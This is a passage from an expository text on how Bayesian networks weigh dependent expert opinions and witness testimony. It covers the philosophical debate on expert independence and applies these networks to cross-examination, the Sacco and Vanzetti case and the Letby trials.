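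Bailey can do better if she knows when to defer. Suppose half of the crash sites she examines are clear and half are doubtful, and she is right about 95% of the clear ones and 65% of the doubtful ones. If she copies Campbell only in the doubtful cases, and Campbell is right about 80% of those, she is right 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 87.5% of the time. She can also do better if Campbell's report contains measurements she hadn't made. Either is plausible for real experts, so the advantage could well be common, but it has to be argued for in each case.

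*Dependencies in evidential reports* (Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) gives a general proof that such advantages exist when the reports are incomplete or contradict each other. The earlier paper adds that independence "always" gives more support when the reports agree. That is true if error rates halve and double, but not for every table. If g is 0.1 and b is less than 0.225, Bailey's agreement has an L above 4. For example, if b is 0.21, Bailey is helped by good reports and hardly misled by bad ones, so two agreeing reports raise the probability of sabotage to 0.945, compared with 0.941 for independent experts.

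### The guru and the followers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that a layperson who can't judge the evidence can be misled by siding with whichever view has more experts behind it. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions. A well-known model of consensus by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner would therefore give every follower a positive weight, and enough followers would outweigh any opposition.

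Goldman answers with Bayes' rule. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe H. The likelihood ratio of their two opinions together is

[P(X | H) × P(Y | X, H)] / [P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, not H)]

If Y blindly follows X, both probabilities of Y's opinion are 1, so L = 1, as for the official who merely repeated a colleague.

The follower needn't be completely blind. Suppose Y adopts X's opinion only 80% of the time, or 40%, but is equally likely to adopt it whether H is true or false. L is still 1, and Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The graph is a chain:

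```
H → GURU → FOLLOWER
```

The guru's opinion screens off the follower's from the truth, as the forecast did for a friend's report.

The chain guarantees L = 1, but L can also be 1 without the chain. Suppose Bailey repeats every report of sabotage, to be safe, but carefully checks every report that there was none. Her agreement then adds evidence only when Campbell reports no sabotage. The graph needs an arrow from H to Bailey, and only Bailey's probability table shows that this arrow makes no difference when Campbell reports sabotage. Goldman's condition applies to a single agreement, so it is more exact here than the graph.

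A second expert's agreement adds support only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second expert may reach the belief independently, like a second eyewitness or a scientist who runs a separate experiment. Or the second expert may listen to the first's reasons, think of objections the first never considered, and find that those objections fail. The second expert's belief then depends partly on the first, but the second expert was in a position to notice a mistake.

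The number of people on each side is therefore a poor guide without information about L. Suppose a guru and a hundred blind followers deny H, three independent experts assert it, and the guru and the three experts are each right 80% of the time. The followers add no evidence, the guru's report cancels one expert's, and the other two experts' reports make H 94% probable. Goldman's own example is a world in which creationists outnumber evolutionary biologists. If creationists depend more heavily on the leaders of their movement, a layperson who knows this has no reason to side with them.

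Goldman reports a suggestion by the philosopher John Pollock for laypeople who don't know which experts follow others. They should assume that the experts are independent given H, unless there is evidence otherwise, and may then count them. But complete agreement in a large group is itself evidence against independence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 90% chance that a group's members are independent and a 10% chance that all of them repeat the first. Each independent expert is right 80% of the time, and everyone says "yes".

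| Experts who all say "yes" | Certainly independent | 10% chance that all repeat the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

If a hundred independent experts are each right 80% of the time, about twenty of them should disagree with the rest. If none does, the listener should conclude that they are repeating the first expert, so their shared opinion is only 80% reliable. A few dissenters would make the majority's opinion stronger evidence. Real experts are not all independent or all repeating one another, so confidence would usually fall less steeply as more of them agree, but a small doubt about independence matters far more in a large group than in a small one.

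### Followers who choose their guru

David Coady objected in 2006 that a follower's agreement can be evidence even if the follower never questions anything the expert says. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with a weather forecaster in Porto Alegre. Sensible people believe the forecaster's prediction of a cold day because they know the forecaster's record. Coady says they may be good judges of meteorologists even if they are bad meteorologists themselves. Someone who learns that they trust this forecaster has a new reason to trust the forecast.

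Coady takes this to show that Goldman's principle is false, and locates the mistake in an assumption that the probabilities stay constant. The probabilities in Goldman's argument are the listener's degrees of belief, and they should change when the listener learns whom other people trust. A network shows what this means. Let REL record whether the guru is reliable, and suppose the followers can partly tell:

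```
H → GURU → FOLLOWER
     ↑        ↑
    REL  →→→→→
```

The guru's opinion is now a collider on the path H → GURU ← REL → FOLLOWER. Hearing it opens that path, so it no longer screens off the follower's opinion from H.

The official from the earlier sections is reliable with probability 0.5, in which case he is always right. Otherwise he says "yes" at random half the time. If the prior of H is 0.5, his "yes" raises the probability of H to 0.75. Suppose a follower accepts the official's word with probability 0.9 if the official is reliable and 0.3 if not, and otherwise has no opinion. What is L when the follower also says "yes"?

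1. If H is true, the official who has said "yes" is reliable with probability 2/3. The follower then agrees with probability 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7.
2. If H is false, the official who has said "yes" must be unreliable, so the follower agrees with probability 0.3.
3. L is 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and the probability of H rises from 0.75 to 0.875.

A second follower who judged the official separately would raise it to 0.95. None of them has looked at the river.

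Coady's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that followers never add anything, but it doesn't show a mistake in Goldman's algebra. In the listener's probabilities, this follower is more likely to agree if H is true, so the follower is not a non-discriminating reflector in Goldman's sense. The two philosophers disagree about which graph describes ordinary followers. Which graph is right depends on whether the followers are good at judging gurus and whether the listener can learn anything from them. If the listener already knows that a forecaster is right exactly 80% of the time, there is nothing left to learn about REL, and followers add nothing.

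### Lackey's challenge and Barnett's answer

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and argued that no account of dependence makes the received view true. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, illustrates the argument with a logic exam. You don't know the answer to a question, so you look at the papers of Anna, Beth and Chad, who are equally good at logic. Anna answered "not p", while Beth and Chad answered "p". You then remember seeing Chad copy from Beth. Most people would now say that the sides are level, rather than two against one. The philosopher Adam Elga called the principle behind this judgement "completely uncontroversial".

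Lackey replies that we never need the principle that dependent opinions don't count, whether Chad copied Beth's answer autonomously or simply parroted it. For Lackey, copying autonomously means checking whether Beth is reliable, watching for reasons to doubt her, and comparing her answer with his own background beliefs. If Chad did this, his agreement is some evidence for the answer. If he parroted her, his belief is irrational, so he isn't Beth's epistemic peer, meaning someone as well informed and as good at weighing the evidence as she is. Lackey formulates the principle for peers, so it doesn't apply to him.

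Barnett rejects the second half of the dilemma. If a peer is someone equally likely to be right, Chad the parrot is Beth's peer, because his answers are the same as hers. The dilemma works only if a peer is someone equally likely to be *rational*. Barnett also describes a case in which everyone is rational. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by their strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. Dawn uses an equally reliable method based on head movements. When a chicken walks past, Dawn says "female" and the millions say "male". The probability that the chicken is male is 50%. Without Dawn's opinion it would be 90%, the same as if only one of the millions had spoken.

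These people may never have met, so no arrow runs from one opinion to another. The graph is the same as for shared evidence, with the method's verdict replacing the forecast, and everyone reports that verdict accurately. The number of people who agree therefore adds no weight, because they all report the same verdict and not because anyone is irrational. This answers Lackey's claim that we can do without the principle.

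Barnett proposes defining dependence by what a listener could have predicted. Chad's opinion is completely dependent on Beth's if someone who knows Beth's opinion can rationally be certain of Chad's before hearing it. The two opinions then count as one. This fits L, because both probabilities in L are 1 if Chad is certain to agree with Beth whether she is right or wrong.

The definition also resolves Lackey's cases of autonomous copying. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad checks her answers before copying them. If he never changes an answer, his agreement adds no evidence, however carefully he checks. If he corrects half of her mistakes and changes none of her right answers, he agrees with probability 1 when she is right and 0.5 when she is wrong. L is then 2, and his agreement raises the probability of "p" from 0.83 to 0.91.

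If Chad checks only whether Beth is generally reliable, his agreement gives you new evidence when you don't yet know his verdict on her, as in the case of the follower and the official. It gives you none if you already know that he trusts her. With the numbers from that case, knowing in advance that a follower trusts the official raises the official's reliability from 0.5 to 0.75. The official's "yes" then raises the probability of H to 0.875, and the follower's agreement leaves it there. Barnett separates Chad's trust from his answer by imagining that Chad falls ill and misses the exam. His trust in Beth would support her answer just as much.

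Barnett uses another example to show that requiring an answer to be predictable with certainty is too strict as a general test. Chad rolls a die, copies Beth's answer unless it lands on six, and writes the opposite if it does. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not. But if you have seen Beth's paper, you learn from his only whether the die landed on six. Barnett treats this as a mixture of two defects, dependence on a known opinion and noise. L covers both, because Chad agrees with Beth with probability 5/6 whether she is right or wrong.

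The test must also include everyone whose opinion is already known. If a fourth student always adopts the majority view of Anna, Beth and Chad, you can't determine the fourth student's answer from any one of theirs, but you can from all three. So the fourth student adds no information once you have the other three answers, even though that student may be the most accurate of the four.

The table compares the different kinds of second opinion, given that the first person has said "yes".

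| Second person | Chance of agreeing if H is true | Chance of agreeing if H is false | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copier with a die | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Copier who corrects half the mistakes | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Bailey, who has read Campbell's report | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| Follower who judged the official | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.33 |
| Independent expert, right 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |

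All four philosophers could accept this table. They disagree partly about what "completely dependent" means. Lackey counts Chad's belief as completely dependent if it is based entirely on Beth's answer, whatever he did before relying on it. Barnett counts Chad as only partly dependent if he might have rejected the answer. The philosophers also disagree, as in Coady's case, about whether the follower has a separate route to the truth or to the guru's reliability, and so about which graph is right.

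The remaining disagreement is about how often real experts who defer to a colleague would have caught the colleague's mistakes, and nobody can settle it in general. Goldman thinks laypeople seldom know enough to estimate this probability, and so seldom have good reason to go by modest differences in the number of experts on each side. He allows that scientists, who tend to criticize one another, may be partly independent. On the most extreme social theories of science, scientists' beliefs come only from negotiation with other scientists. Someone who accepted such a theory would have to set L to 1 for every scientist after the first.

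Lackey's more modest claim, that the weight of an opinion doesn't track its degree of independence, is right. The Bailey with g = 0.1 and b = 0.21 depends on Campbell, but her agreement has a higher L than agreement from an independent expert who is right 80% of the time.

### Should experts ignore one another?

Experts have to decide whether to read their colleagues' reports. Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* begins with the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's argument that ignoring them is incoherent. If I trust my own judgement because I am careful and well informed, I must also trust others who are equally so. Dellsén grants this for belief but distinguishes belief from what he calls expert acceptance, which is what someone treats as true when speaking as an expert. A doctor giving a second opinion may be asked to set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report only what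 the symptoms and tests indicate, even if she privately believes something else. Bailey could do the same after reading Campbell's report.

Such autonomy benefits the people who rely on the experts. Dellsén argues that, other things being equal, agreement among more autonomous experts is a better sign of truth. His proof compares two groups of experts. He measures dependence by dividing the probability that all the experts accept H by what it would be if their opinions were unrelated. For Bailey and Campbell, who each say "sabotage" half the time, this is 0.34/0.25 = 1.36 if they work alone and 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 if Bailey reads Campbell's report. It is above 1 even when they work alone because both respond to the truth.

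1. Each expert in one group accepts H exactly as often as a counterpart in the other. The more dependent group must then agree on H more often overall.
2. Both groups are equally likely to agree on H when H is true.
3. The extra agreements in the dependent group must therefore all occur when H is false, so its agreement is a weaker sign that H is true.

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, objects that the second step is not a neutral way of holding expertise constant. If the groups were instead equally likely to agree on H when it is *false*, the dependent group's extra agreements would occur only when H is true, so its agreement would be stronger evidence for H. This happens in Bailey's table if her error rate falls to 0.1 after a correct report and stays at 0.2 after a wrong one. The probability of agreeing on a false claim of sabotage is then 0.04, the same as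 for independent experts, while the probability of agreeing on a true one rises from 0.64 to 0.72. Agreement makes sabotage 94.7% probable, up from 94.1% for independent experts.

Dellsén also gives a version of the proof that replaces the disputed step with the condition that dependence rises by a larger factor than the chance of agreeing on the truth. The original sabotage example meets this condition, with factors of 1.18 and 1.125. But if each expert accepts H equally often in both groups, the condition is just the conclusion rearranged by Bayes' rule. So Wright is right that no purely formal argument can show that autonomy makes agreement more reliable, because that also requires an assumption about how conferring affects the experts' mistakes.

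Wright proposes that groups make fewer mistakes when they bring a wider range of critical viewpoints to a hypothesis. The group loses a viewpoint when an expert simply gives in to a colleague. This is a real risk on the Norwegian and Swedish government commissions that Wright describes, where the value of a joint report creates pressure to agree. The group doesn't lose a viewpoint when an expert tests a colleague's argument against their own knowledge and is persuaded. The experts' opinions become more dependent in the statistical sense, although each has decided autonomously. Ten identical experts add no more viewpoints than one, even if they decide separately, because they amount to checking the same evidence ten times. On this view, the second expert should be unlikely to agree when the first is wrong, and different training and a willingness to object both help to keep that chance low.

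Autonomy also has a disadvantage, as Dellsén acknowledges. Bailey and Campbell agree 68% of the time if they work alone and 80% if Bailey reads Campbell's report. An investigator who has both reports and must say whether there was sabotage will be right 80% of the time if the experts worked alone, and 84% if Bailey read Campbell's report and the investigator always sides with Bailey. But an investigator who must be at least 92% sure before accusing anyone could never be sure enough if Bailey had read Campbell's report, because the two reports together make sabotage at most 90% probable. If the experts had worked alone, their reports would be enough whenever they agreed on sabotage.

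### Experts who state probabilities

Whether an expert reads a colleague's report matters less if experts state how confident they are and the listener knows whether the expert read it. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, asks what a listener should believe after hearing probabilities from two experts, Ivy and Zack, if the listener would adopt either one's probability on hearing it alone. He answers that it depends on how the experts' evidence is related, and illustrates this with an example involving marbles.

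An urn contains 25 white and 25 black marbles, and one of them carries an invisible mark. Ivy sees a jar with the marked marble and nine others drawn at random. If eight of the ten are white, Ivy says that the marked marble is white with probability 0.8. Zack then sees the marked marble with nine newly drawn ones and also says 0.8. With a prior of 0.5, the combined probability for two such independent figures y and z is

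yz / (yz + (1 − y)(1 − z))

which is 0.94, as for two independent experts on the crash. If Zack had seen the same jar, the answer would be 0.80. If some of the marbles were the same, it lies in between, and Weatherson finds that it moves almost in a straight line from one extreme to the other as more marbles change. With half the evidence in common, his rule of thumb gives 0.87. Averaging the two figures gives 0.80 in every case, so no averaging rule can be right in general.

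The same reasoning applies when one expert's report depends directly on another's. Suppose Zack has a fresh jar but hears Ivy's 0.80 before speaking, and combines it correctly with his own evidence. If he says 0.94, his own jar must have contained eight white marbles, and the listener should also believe 0.94. Putting 0.80 and 0.94 into the formula would give 0.98, which counts Ivy's evidence twice. If he says 0.80, his own jar was evenly split and added nothing, so the listener should believe 0.80, but the formula would give 0.94.

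Zack could instead set Ivy's figure aside, like Dellsén's doctor, and report only what his own jar supports. The listener would then use the formula and get the same answers as before, 0.94 if Zack's jar supports 0.8 and 0.80 if it supports 0.5. As long as Zack calculates correctly, conferring loses no information. But a listener who hears "0.8" from both experts doesn't know whether Zack has already included Ivy's evidence, so the right answer could be 0.80 or 0.94.

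## Witnesses in a criminal trial

Ivy and Zack report exactly what their jars support, but a witness in court can go wrong at several points between an event and a sworn statement about it. So far, the reliability variable has covered all of those points. Testimony is a clear example of the claim in Schum's *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (2013) that, except in contrived examples, all reasoning from evidence runs through chains, often of many links.

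### From the event to the witness box

Suppose someone attacks a man outside a bar at night, and a witness testifies: "I saw the defendant run away." Let H be the hypothesis that the defendant was the attacker, and suppose the other evidence makes H 50% probable. Schum's three stages of testimony, which Dawid and Mortera turned into a reusable network fragment, put the statement three steps from the event it describes:

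```
H → RAN → SENSED → BELIEVED → SAID
            ↑         ↑        ↑
          VIEW      BIAS     MOTIVE
```

The node RAN represents whether the defendant ran away, and the other three nodes represent the stages. At the first stage, whether the witness senses the defendant's features depends on eyesight and on the view. Dawid and Mortera call having a view "competence", and give the example of a witness who lacks it because they are hiding under a table. At the next stage, expectation or prejudice can make the witness mistake a vague shape for a familiar face. At the last stage, the witness may lie.

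The numbers below are invented. Each row gives the chance of a "yes" at one step.

| Step | If the step before was "yes" | If the step before was "no" |
|---|---|---|
| RAN (the step before is H) | 1 | 0.1 |
| SENSED | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| BELIEVED | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| SAID | 0.98 | 0.05 |

We can calculate the probabilities one step at a time along the chain. If the defendant is innocent, the witness senses the defendant's features with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and so believes it was the defendant with probability 0.18 × 0.95 + 0.82 × 0.1 = 0.253. The same method gives the other entries in the next table, which compares what the court could conclude if it could observe each step directly.

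| What the court knows | Probability if guilty | Probability if innocent | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defendant ran away | 1 | 0.100 | 10 | 0.91 |
| The witness sensed the defendant | 0.900 | 0.180 | 5 | 0.83 |
| The witness believes it was the defendant | 0.865 | 0.253 | 3.4 | 0.77 |
| The witness says it was the defendant | 0.854 | 0.285 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

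A real court has only the last row, which covers the whole chain. Its likelihood ratio is 3, although each link by itself has a ratio of at least 9. The witness rarely fails to name a guilty defendant, so the ratio falls because each step adds false accusations. An innocent defendant who stayed put is still named 22% of the time.

For one statement, two numbers would be enough, as they were for the single official. The separate steps are useful when the court learns something that affects only one of them. If the witness has a grudge, and would name the defendant half the time even when they believed it was someone else, the likelihood ratio falls from 3.0 to 1.5 and the probability of guilt to 0.60. A motive can also strengthen a statement as evidence. Suppose the witness is the defendant's friend, who would admit a sighting only half the time and would almost never invent one. The ratio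 is then 3.4, because a friend who accuses the defendant is hardly ever lying.

The graph also shows when a line of questioning is pointless. If the witness wrote down what they believed in a diary that same night, and nobody doubts the diary, then BELIEVED blocks the path from RAN to SAID. A motive to lie in court then has no bearing on RAN, but how well the witness could see and the witness's prejudices still do.

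A court also cannot infer how trustworthy one statement is from the witness's general error rates. Biedermann makes this point about forensic experts in *Distinguishing exogenously and endogenously defined reliability from individual report accuracy*. Forensic fields have answered criticism by running large tests of how often examiners are wrong. Biedermann argues that such tests are necessary but describe an average, and that the accuracy of one report also depends on other things. One of these is how probable the claim was beforehand, as with the burglar alarm. The statement above raises the probability that the defendant ran away from 0.55 to 0.82, but it would raise a probability of 0.01 only to 0.04.

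### What cross-examination changes

Di Bello's *A Probabilistic Analysis of Cross-examination Using Bayesian Networks* borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Pollock between two ways of challenging a witness's statement. Some answers given in cross-examination undercut the statement by weakening the link between it and the fact it reports, without supporting any rival story. Others rebut the statement by supporting a fact that is incompatible with it.

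An admission that the witness stood far away is an undercutting answer. Its graph is the familiar collider:

```
H → REPORT ← DISTANCE
```

Distance has no arrow to H because where the witness stood does not affect who attacked the man. Di Bello fills in the table from an experiment by Lampinen and colleagues (2014) on how well people recognise faces. The last column assumes a prior of 0.5.

| Distance in yards | Correct identifications | False identifications | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt |
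|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 15% | 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 55% | 35% | 1.6 | 0.61 |

Suppose the jurors think the witness was equally likely to have been right beside the attacker or 40 yards away. Averaging those two rows gives 65% and 25%, so after the identification the probability of guilt is 0.72. If the witness then admits to having been 40 yards away, the probability falls to 0.61. If the jurors learn instead that the witness was right beside the attacker, it rises to 0.83.

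Di Bello proves that an undercutting answer always weakens the statement. Because distance and guilt are independent, the jurors average the near and far rows with the same weights whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The ratio of these averages lies between the two separate ratios, so learning that the lower one applies must reduce the jurors' ratio. The definition of "undercutting" compares likelihood ratios, not just false identification rates, because bad conditions can make witnesses more cautious. If darkness cut correct identifications from 75% to 20% and false ones from 15% to 10%, fewer innocent people would be accused, but the likelihood ratio would still fall from 5 to 2. In the extreme case, a witness testified only because somebody paid for it, so the ratio is 1 and belief returns to the prior.

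In this example, 0.72 is halfway between 0.83 and 0.61, and the two answers are equally likely once the jurors have heard the identification. So jurors who reason well should expect the answer to leave their probability unchanged on average. But manuals advise lawyers to ask only the questions they need to, since an answer can help the other side. If the defence never asks about the distance, this is some evidence that the witness was close.

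The answer about distance is also a report, and the witness may be mistaken or lying. Di Bello therefore adds a node for what cross-examination uncovers, with an arrow from DISTANCE. Suppose a witness who stood 40 yards away admits it only 70% of the time, while a witness who stood close always reports it truthfully. Then the answer "I was right there" raises the probability of guilt to 0.78 instead of 0.83.

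Another kind of answer does not damage the witness's credibility. The witness may agree that a second person also ran away, and may not have mentioned it earlier because the prosecutor didn't ask. Suppose two people were at the scene and one of them was the attacker. The attacker certainly ran, and an innocent person would have run with probability 0.1. If the witness makes no mistakes, the statement "the defendant ran" raises the probability of guilt to 0.91. The statement "they both ran" has probability 0.1 whichever of the two was the attacker, so the probability of guilt returns to its initial 0.50. The answer weakens the link between running away and guilt, but not the link between running away and the witness's statement.

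### When the witness tells two stories

Di Bello's example of a rebutting answer is a witness who first says that they dropped the defendant near the park where the crime took place. Under cross-examination the witness says that they were with the defendant in a bar all night. The hypotheses PARK and BAR can't both be true, so the graph needs an arrow between them:

```
PARK  →  BAR
 ↓        ↓
REP1     REP2
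```

Suppose each statement is three times as likely to be made if it is true as if it is false, and let b be the probability that the defendant was in the bar if not in the park. The second statement's effect on the probability of PARK can be calculated in three steps.

1. If the defendant was in the park, the second statement is false. Call its probability in that case f.
2. If not, the defendant was in the bar with probability b, so the statement has probability b × 3f + (1 − b) × f.
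3. The likelihood ratio for PARK is the first of these divided by the second, which is 1 / (1 + 2b).

With a prior of 0.5, the first statement raises the probability of PARK to 0.75. If the bar is the only alternative to the park, b is 1 and the second statement lowers the probability back to 0.5. If the defendant could have been in many other places and b is 0.25, the probability falls only to 0.67. Di Bello's lesson for defence lawyers is that strong evidence for an alternative story does little to weaken the prosecution's case if the story was improbable from the start.

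So far it makes no difference whether one witness made both statements or two witnesses made one each. Di Bello shows that a witness's reluctance to contradict their own story does not by itself make a contradictory statement stronger evidence, though most people would probably think it does. Suppose the witness would mention the bar with probability 0.6 if the statement were true and 0.2 if it were false, and reluctance to contradict the first statement cuts both probabilities to a tenth of their value. They become 0.06 and 0.02, and the ratio is still 3. Reluctance makes the second statement stronger evidence only if it reduces the probability of a true statement by a smaller proportion than that of a false one.

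Di Bello concludes that the two cases seem to differ, but that the difference is hard to find in a Bayesian network. A network with a single reliability variable for both statements does produce a difference. Suppose the defendant was in the park, in the bar or at home, each with probability 1/3, and a witness is reliable with probability 0.5 and otherwise names a place at random. One mention of the park raises the probability of PARK to 0.67. If a different witness then says "bar", it falls to 0.44, because one of the two may still be reliable. If the same witness says "bar", it falls to 0.33, the prior. A reliable witness would not name two places, so in this model the contradiction proves that the witness is guessing and removes the value of both statements. Real witnesses make honest mistakes and correct them, so the true effect is probably smaller.

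Whether Wigmore was right therefore depends on how many of the relevant circumstances cross-examination reveals. Di Bello is certain that finding them helps a court get at the truth, but finds it debatable whether cross-examination is the best way to do so. A defendant may go free because a skilful lawyer found every weakness in the evidence, while another defendant facing the same evidence may not go free.

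### Sacco and Vanzetti

In July 1921 a Massachusetts jury convicted two anarchists, Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, of shooting a payroll guard named Berardelli during a robbery in South Braintree. The state executed them in 1927. People still argue about their guilt, and *Arguments in the Sacco and Vanzetti case* notes that many consider the trial one of the worst miscarriages of justice in American history. In 1996 the statistician Jay Kadane and Schum published a probabilistic analysis of all the evidence, and Schum later described their method.

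They considered 395 items, 226 from the trial and 169 that came to light afterwards. They organised them with a method Wigmore devised in 1913, in which the analyst writes a numbered list of propositions and then draws a chart linking each item of evidence to what it is meant to prove. The law determines which propositions go at the top of the chart. Here the prosecution had to prove that somebody killed Berardelli, that it happened during a robbery of the payroll, and that Sacco, with Vanzetti's help, fired the shots. The defence contested only the last of these. Wigmore's arrows run from evidence to hypothesis, the direction in which a jury reasons, and Schum's colleagues have often teased him for drawing them the "wrong" way round.

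Kadane and Schum took the prosecutors' standpoint and built arguments, divided into 28 sectors, from the 164 items that bore directly on one of the three points. The other 231 items were what Schum calls ancillary evidence, which is evidence about the strength of other evidence. For example, Lewis Pelser, who worked in a shoe factory above the street, identified Sacco as a man he had seen from the window during the shooting. A fellow worker named Constantino testified that Pelser had dived under a workbench when the shots were fired. Constantino's testimony bears on whether Pelser could have seen the shooting, not on who shot Berardelli.

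Distance plays this role in Di Bello's graph, but Kadane and Schum kept such items outside the network. They used the items to judge how likely Pelser was to identify Sacco if Sacco was there, and how likely if he wasn't. Schum defends the choice by pointing out that no statistics exist for a single event in 1920, so without the ancillary evidence an analyst would have no basis for any probability. Leaving these items out also keeps the graph small, but the reasoning from the workbench to the probability stays in the analyst's head, where nobody else can check it.

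The same sector contains the clearest treatment of dependent witnesses. A second prosecution witness, Wade, stood about 150 feet away in the street and would say only that he had seen a man who looked like Sacco. With E for "Sacco was at the scene" and F for "someone who looked like Sacco was at the scene", the graph is

```
H → E → PELSER
      ↘ F → WADE
```

Even if the two men never conferred, their statements are partly redundant because both bear on Sacco's guilt through his presence at the scene. The numbers in this example are invented, but the formulas are Kadane and Schum's. Sacco was at the scene with probability 0.1 if he didn't shoot Berardelli, and a lookalike was there with probability 0.1 if Sacco wasn't. Each witness gives his statement with probability 0.8 if what he describes was there and 0.1 if it wasn't.

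1. If Sacco was the killer, he was at the scene, so Pelser identifies him with probability 0.8. If he wasn't, Pelser does so with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. The likelihood ratio is 4.7.
2. Wade's statement alone has probability 0.8 if Sacco was the killer. If he wasn't, E has probability 0.1, F has probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the statement has probability 0.19 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.233. The ratio is 3.4.
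3. After Pelser's statement, E has probability 0.08/0.17 = 0.47 even if Sacco was not the killer. This raises F to 0.52 and Wade's statement to 0.47, so the ratio is only 1.7.

If Pelser could not be wrong, Wade's testimony would add nothing, since anyone who knows Sacco was there also knows that someone who looked like him was there. If Pelser was under the workbench and saw nothing, his statement is worthless, but Wade's ratio rises back to 3.4. A defence lawyer who discredits one of two redundant witnesses therefore gains less than it appears.

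Evidence can also be stronger in combination. Dr Magrath, who performed the autopsy, marked four bullets and testified that the one marked III had killed Berardelli. The prosecution offered evidence that this bullet came from a Colt pistol found on Sacco when he was arrested. That alone doesn't show that Sacco was the killer, since someone else might have used the gun. Pelser said that Sacco had fired a weapon, but that alone doesn't show that Sacco's shot was the fatal one. If Sacco fired that Colt during the robbery and the fatal bullet came from it, the case is nearly complete. The two facts are dependent given H, as Pelser's and Wade's statements are, but here the dependence makes the combined evidence stronger.

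All the probabilities were Kadane and Schum's own judgements. They put different sets of beliefs about the witnesses into the formulas and worked out how strong the evidence would be for a person who held each set, without treating any one set as correct. They did this by hand for the simpler sectors and used a program called Ergo for those that were too complicated, such as the firearms.

### A story told before or after the laboratory report

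A defendant is also a witness, with an obvious motive to claim innocence. In *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, Mortera and Thompson (2025) analyse a case closely based on one in California on which Thompson advised the defence. A drug dealer has been stabbed in a dark park. Police saw the defendant run from the park with the victim's blood on his clothes, a local resident had seen nobody else nearby, and the defendant wouldn't answer questions. His lawyer says that he was there to buy drugs and saw a third man stab the dealer.

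Two more pieces of evidence then emerge. The defendant says that the killer was "a huge Samoan guy". Pacific Islanders make up about 1% of the city's population. A consultant reports that a bloodstain at the scene has a DNA profile that matches neither man and is about 300 times as probable for a Samoan as for someone from another group. It may matter which of these reports came first.

Philosophers of science have disagreed for over 150 years about a general form of this question. Some think a theory gains more support from a fact it predicted than from one it was designed to fit, while others think only the logical relation between theory and fact counts. Mortera and Thompson's network gives the following probabilities of guilt, from a prior of 0.5.

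| What the court has learnt | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| Running, the blood, nobody else seen, silence | 0.97 |
| Also: the defendant blames a Samoan | 0.99 |
| Also: the DNA suggests a Samoan | 0.84 |
| Also: the defendant had not heard about the DNA | 0.36 |
| Or instead: the defendant had heard about it | over 0.90 |

A short calculation with their numbers comes close to the 0.36. The first four facts make the odds of guilt about 38 to 1. A killer who knew nothing of the DNA would invent a Samoan with probability 0.05, while a truthful witness would name one with probability 0.01, the chance that a killer is Samoan. The claim therefore multiplies the odds by 5, to 188 to 1. The DNA evidence is 300 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is a lie, so the odds fall to about 0.6 to 1, a 38% probability of guilt. If the defendant had heard about the DNA, a guilty man would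 certainly blame a Samoan, so his statement is hardly any evidence.

The graph shows this as an arrow from the DNA report to the defendant's statement, like the arrow from Campbell's report to Bailey's. When the defendant hasn't heard about the report, it doesn't influence his statement, and the two support each other as independent sources do. Mortera and Thompson conclude that evidence doesn't deserve more weight just for being new or old. Here the new evidence is whichever came second, the DNA report or the defendant's statement. For the blood and the running, the order makes no difference.

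They expect the order to matter when someone shapes the evidence to fit a theory or shapes a theory to fit the evidence. The first happens when a forensic scientist knows that an eyewitness has already picked out the suspect and so becomes more inclined to find a match. The second happens when researchers test whether fruit aids digestion, find little evidence that it does, and then report that kumquats do.

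### One witness in several roles

In a nurse's trial, one witness may be a medical expert, a colleague who treated the patient and an eyewitness to the nurse's actions. *Using Bayesian Networks to Evaluate Expert Eye-Witness Testimony in Criminal Cases* (2025), a conference abstract, describes such witnesses in the trials of Lucy Letby, a British nurse whom juries convicted of murdering and trying to murder babies. It proposes what may be the first network fragment for a witness with several roles and applies it to the testimony of Dr Ravi Jayaram, using both trials and material that the prosecution disclosed after conviction. In the model, his evidence has poor accuracy and does not support the claim that Letby had the opportunity or the motive to harm a child known as Baby K. The abstract contains neither the graph nor the probabilities, so readers cannot trace this result to particular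 assumptions.

The credibility chain shows why a witness who testifies both to what they saw and as an expert needs separate treatment. All of the witness's statements share a single MOTIVE node, so proof that they lied in one role makes their testimony in the other less credible. An honest mistake about what happened in a room, however, is only weak evidence about their grasp of clinical guidelines, because eyesight and medical knowledge are separate. The witness's expert opinion about what probably happened to a patient can also influence what they remember seeing.

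### Guesswork, disagreement and the courts

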